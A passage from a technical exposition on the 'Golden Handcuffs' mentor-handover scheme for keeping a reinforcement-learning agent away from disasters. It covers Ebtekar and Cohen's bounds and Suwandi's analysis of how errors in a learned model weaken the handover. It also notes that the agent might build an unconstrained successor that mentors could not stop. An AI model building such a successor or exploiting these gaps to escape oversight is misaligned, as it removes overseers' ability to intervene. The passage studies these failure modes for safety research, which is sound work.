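which is −1 or lower once p reaches 2/(L + 1). For L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to bring in the mentor.

The disaster hypotheses are programs in the universal mixture that imitate an ordinary environment, use a second program to check the history for some event E, and set all rewards to −L once it detects E. Until E first happens, they predict as well as the ordinary environment does, so they keep about 2^−K(E) of the weight, where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), for a constant C that depends on the programming language, the agent never causes E on its own before a mentor has done so. If E happens for another reason, the mentor takes over immediately.

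This caution decreases as E recurs, because a program needs extra bits to pick out the nth occurrence. For example, when L is 16 times the minimum, the bound allows the agent itself to cause E from the fourth occurrence onwards.

Mentors also take control at random times so that the agent can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent then does about as well as its best mentor on all but a share of steps that shrinks toward zero. In their schedule, a mentor takes over at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and stays in control for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. For γ = 0.99, mentors still choose about 70% of the actions after a million steps and about a quarter after a billion.

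The expected number of additional handovers for safety is finite, at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac1w$$

but L has to double with every extra bit in the description of E. For γ = 0.99, an environment with a 100-bit description and an L of about a million (enough for K(E) + C = 20), the limit is about 7 billion steps. The actual number may be much smaller.

The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it also avoids unprecedented successes that its mentors can't achieve. The guarantee holds only if the mentors never cause the bad event themselves, even in situations the agent has created. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without these constraints, which a mentor could be unable to stop.

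### When the handcuffs use a learned model

Golden Handcuffs depends on the mixture assigning a small probability to disasters that have never happened, and a learned model can easily fail to preserve that probability. Let L be 999, and suppose that after some unusual history the mixture assigns permanent disaster a probability of 0.002, while the learned model assigns it 10⁻⁹. If all other rewards are 1, the value under the mixture is −1, so the mentor should take over. Under the learned model, the value is almost 1. If training reaches this history once in 1,000 episodes, the error adds only about 0.00004 bits per episode to the excess log loss η.

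Suwandi's margin for a single threshold, introduced earlier, applies to the handover decision. If the model's value error is at most b for every policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the planner stops within ζ of the best value under the model, the ideal and the learned rule agree whenever the ideal value is further from the threshold than

$$(L+1)\,b+\zeta$$

If a designer raises the threshold by (L + 1)b, the learned agent will hand over whenever the ideal agent would. The correction doesn't need to include the planner's shortfall ζ, because ζ can only lower the estimated value and cause extra handovers. For L = 9 and b = 0.02, the threshold rises from −1 to −0.8.

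For L = 999 and the same b, it would rise to 19, above the highest possible value, so the mentor would always be in control. To leave the agent any freedom, b has to be below 2/(L + 1), or 0.002. Even for policies that the training data cover perfectly, that requires an η of about 0.00001 bits per episode. A larger L protects against more complex events but requires a more accurate model.

The requirement is hardest to meet in unusual situations, which are the ones the handover is for. If training reaches a history h with probability p(h), the excess log loss over the rest of the episode can be as high as

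$$\eta_h\le\frac{\eta}{p(h)}$$

so the bound on value error grows as 1/√p(h). With an η of 0.0001 and perfect coverage, b is about 0.006 at the start of an episode but 0.06 after a history that occurs in 1% of episodes. Suwandi shows with a two-round example that the division by p(h) is unavoidable. Not every rare history can be this bad, however, because they share one budget. If there are 100 such histories, each with a 1% chance, and one of them reaches the limit, the model must match the mixture after all the others. No bound applies to histories that training never reaches.

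Even if the learned agent and the ideal agent always agree about when to hand over, the learned agent may act unsafely the rest of the time. Suwandi shows this with the earlier near tie between two actions. Suppose each agent hands over if its best value is 0 or less. The ideal agent's best value is 0.5 and the learned agent's is slightly higher, so neither hands over. But they choose different actions, and in the first environment the learned agent earns nothing while the ideal agent earns 1, however small η is.

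This is consistent with Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem, which concerns the exact mixture, but it shows that an approximate version needs a separate guarantee for the actions between handovers. Suwandi leaves that guarantee as an open problem.

### Collecting data under several policies

The remedies so far restrict how the agent uses its model. Better data can reduce the model's errors instead, but only if the new episodes include the actions whose consequences the model gets wrong. For example, if a robot never opens a door in its training data, adding recordings from a thousand more buildings won't help the model predict what happens when it opens one, unless the robot opens doors in those recordings.

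Suwandi separates the two kinds of variety. Let λ be the share of training episodes devoted to some family of environments, and g the share in which the data collector follows a particular policy π from start to finish. Averaged over the family, an agent that follows π then reaches any given history and action at most

$$\frac{1}{\lambda g}$$

times as often as the training data do. If both shares are 1%, the factor is 10,000. Raising λ to 10% lowers it to 1,000, but even a dataset made up entirely of this family leaves a factor of 100. If g is zero, the formula gives no limit for any λ.

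The collector has to choose a policy at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. If it follows π in 10% of ten-step episodes, every history appears in the data at least a tenth as often as it would if the collector always followed π. If the collector instead chooses again at every step, following π with probability 0.1 and otherwise doing something else, it completes all ten steps as π would only once in ten billion episodes.

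In the earlier example with ten binary actions, a coin-flipping collector almost never produced the all-zeros string, so the model's mistake about it added only 0.0008 bits to the excess log loss. If the collector follows "always take action 0" in 5% of episodes, the same mistake adds about 0.04 bits, so correcting it reduces the training loss 50 times as much.

These episodes are useful even when they earn little reward, because the model learns from failed attempts what bad plans lead to. That helps explain why retraining on a planner's own failures improved the robot results described earlier. But the shares of episodes must add up to one, so a collector can give 100 policies 1% each but can't give a large share to every plan a search might consider.

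Episodes simulated by the model can't replace real ones unless there is separate evidence that the simulation is accurate. Real episodes can do harm, so a designer may have to exclude the dangerous actions or leave them to a mentor.
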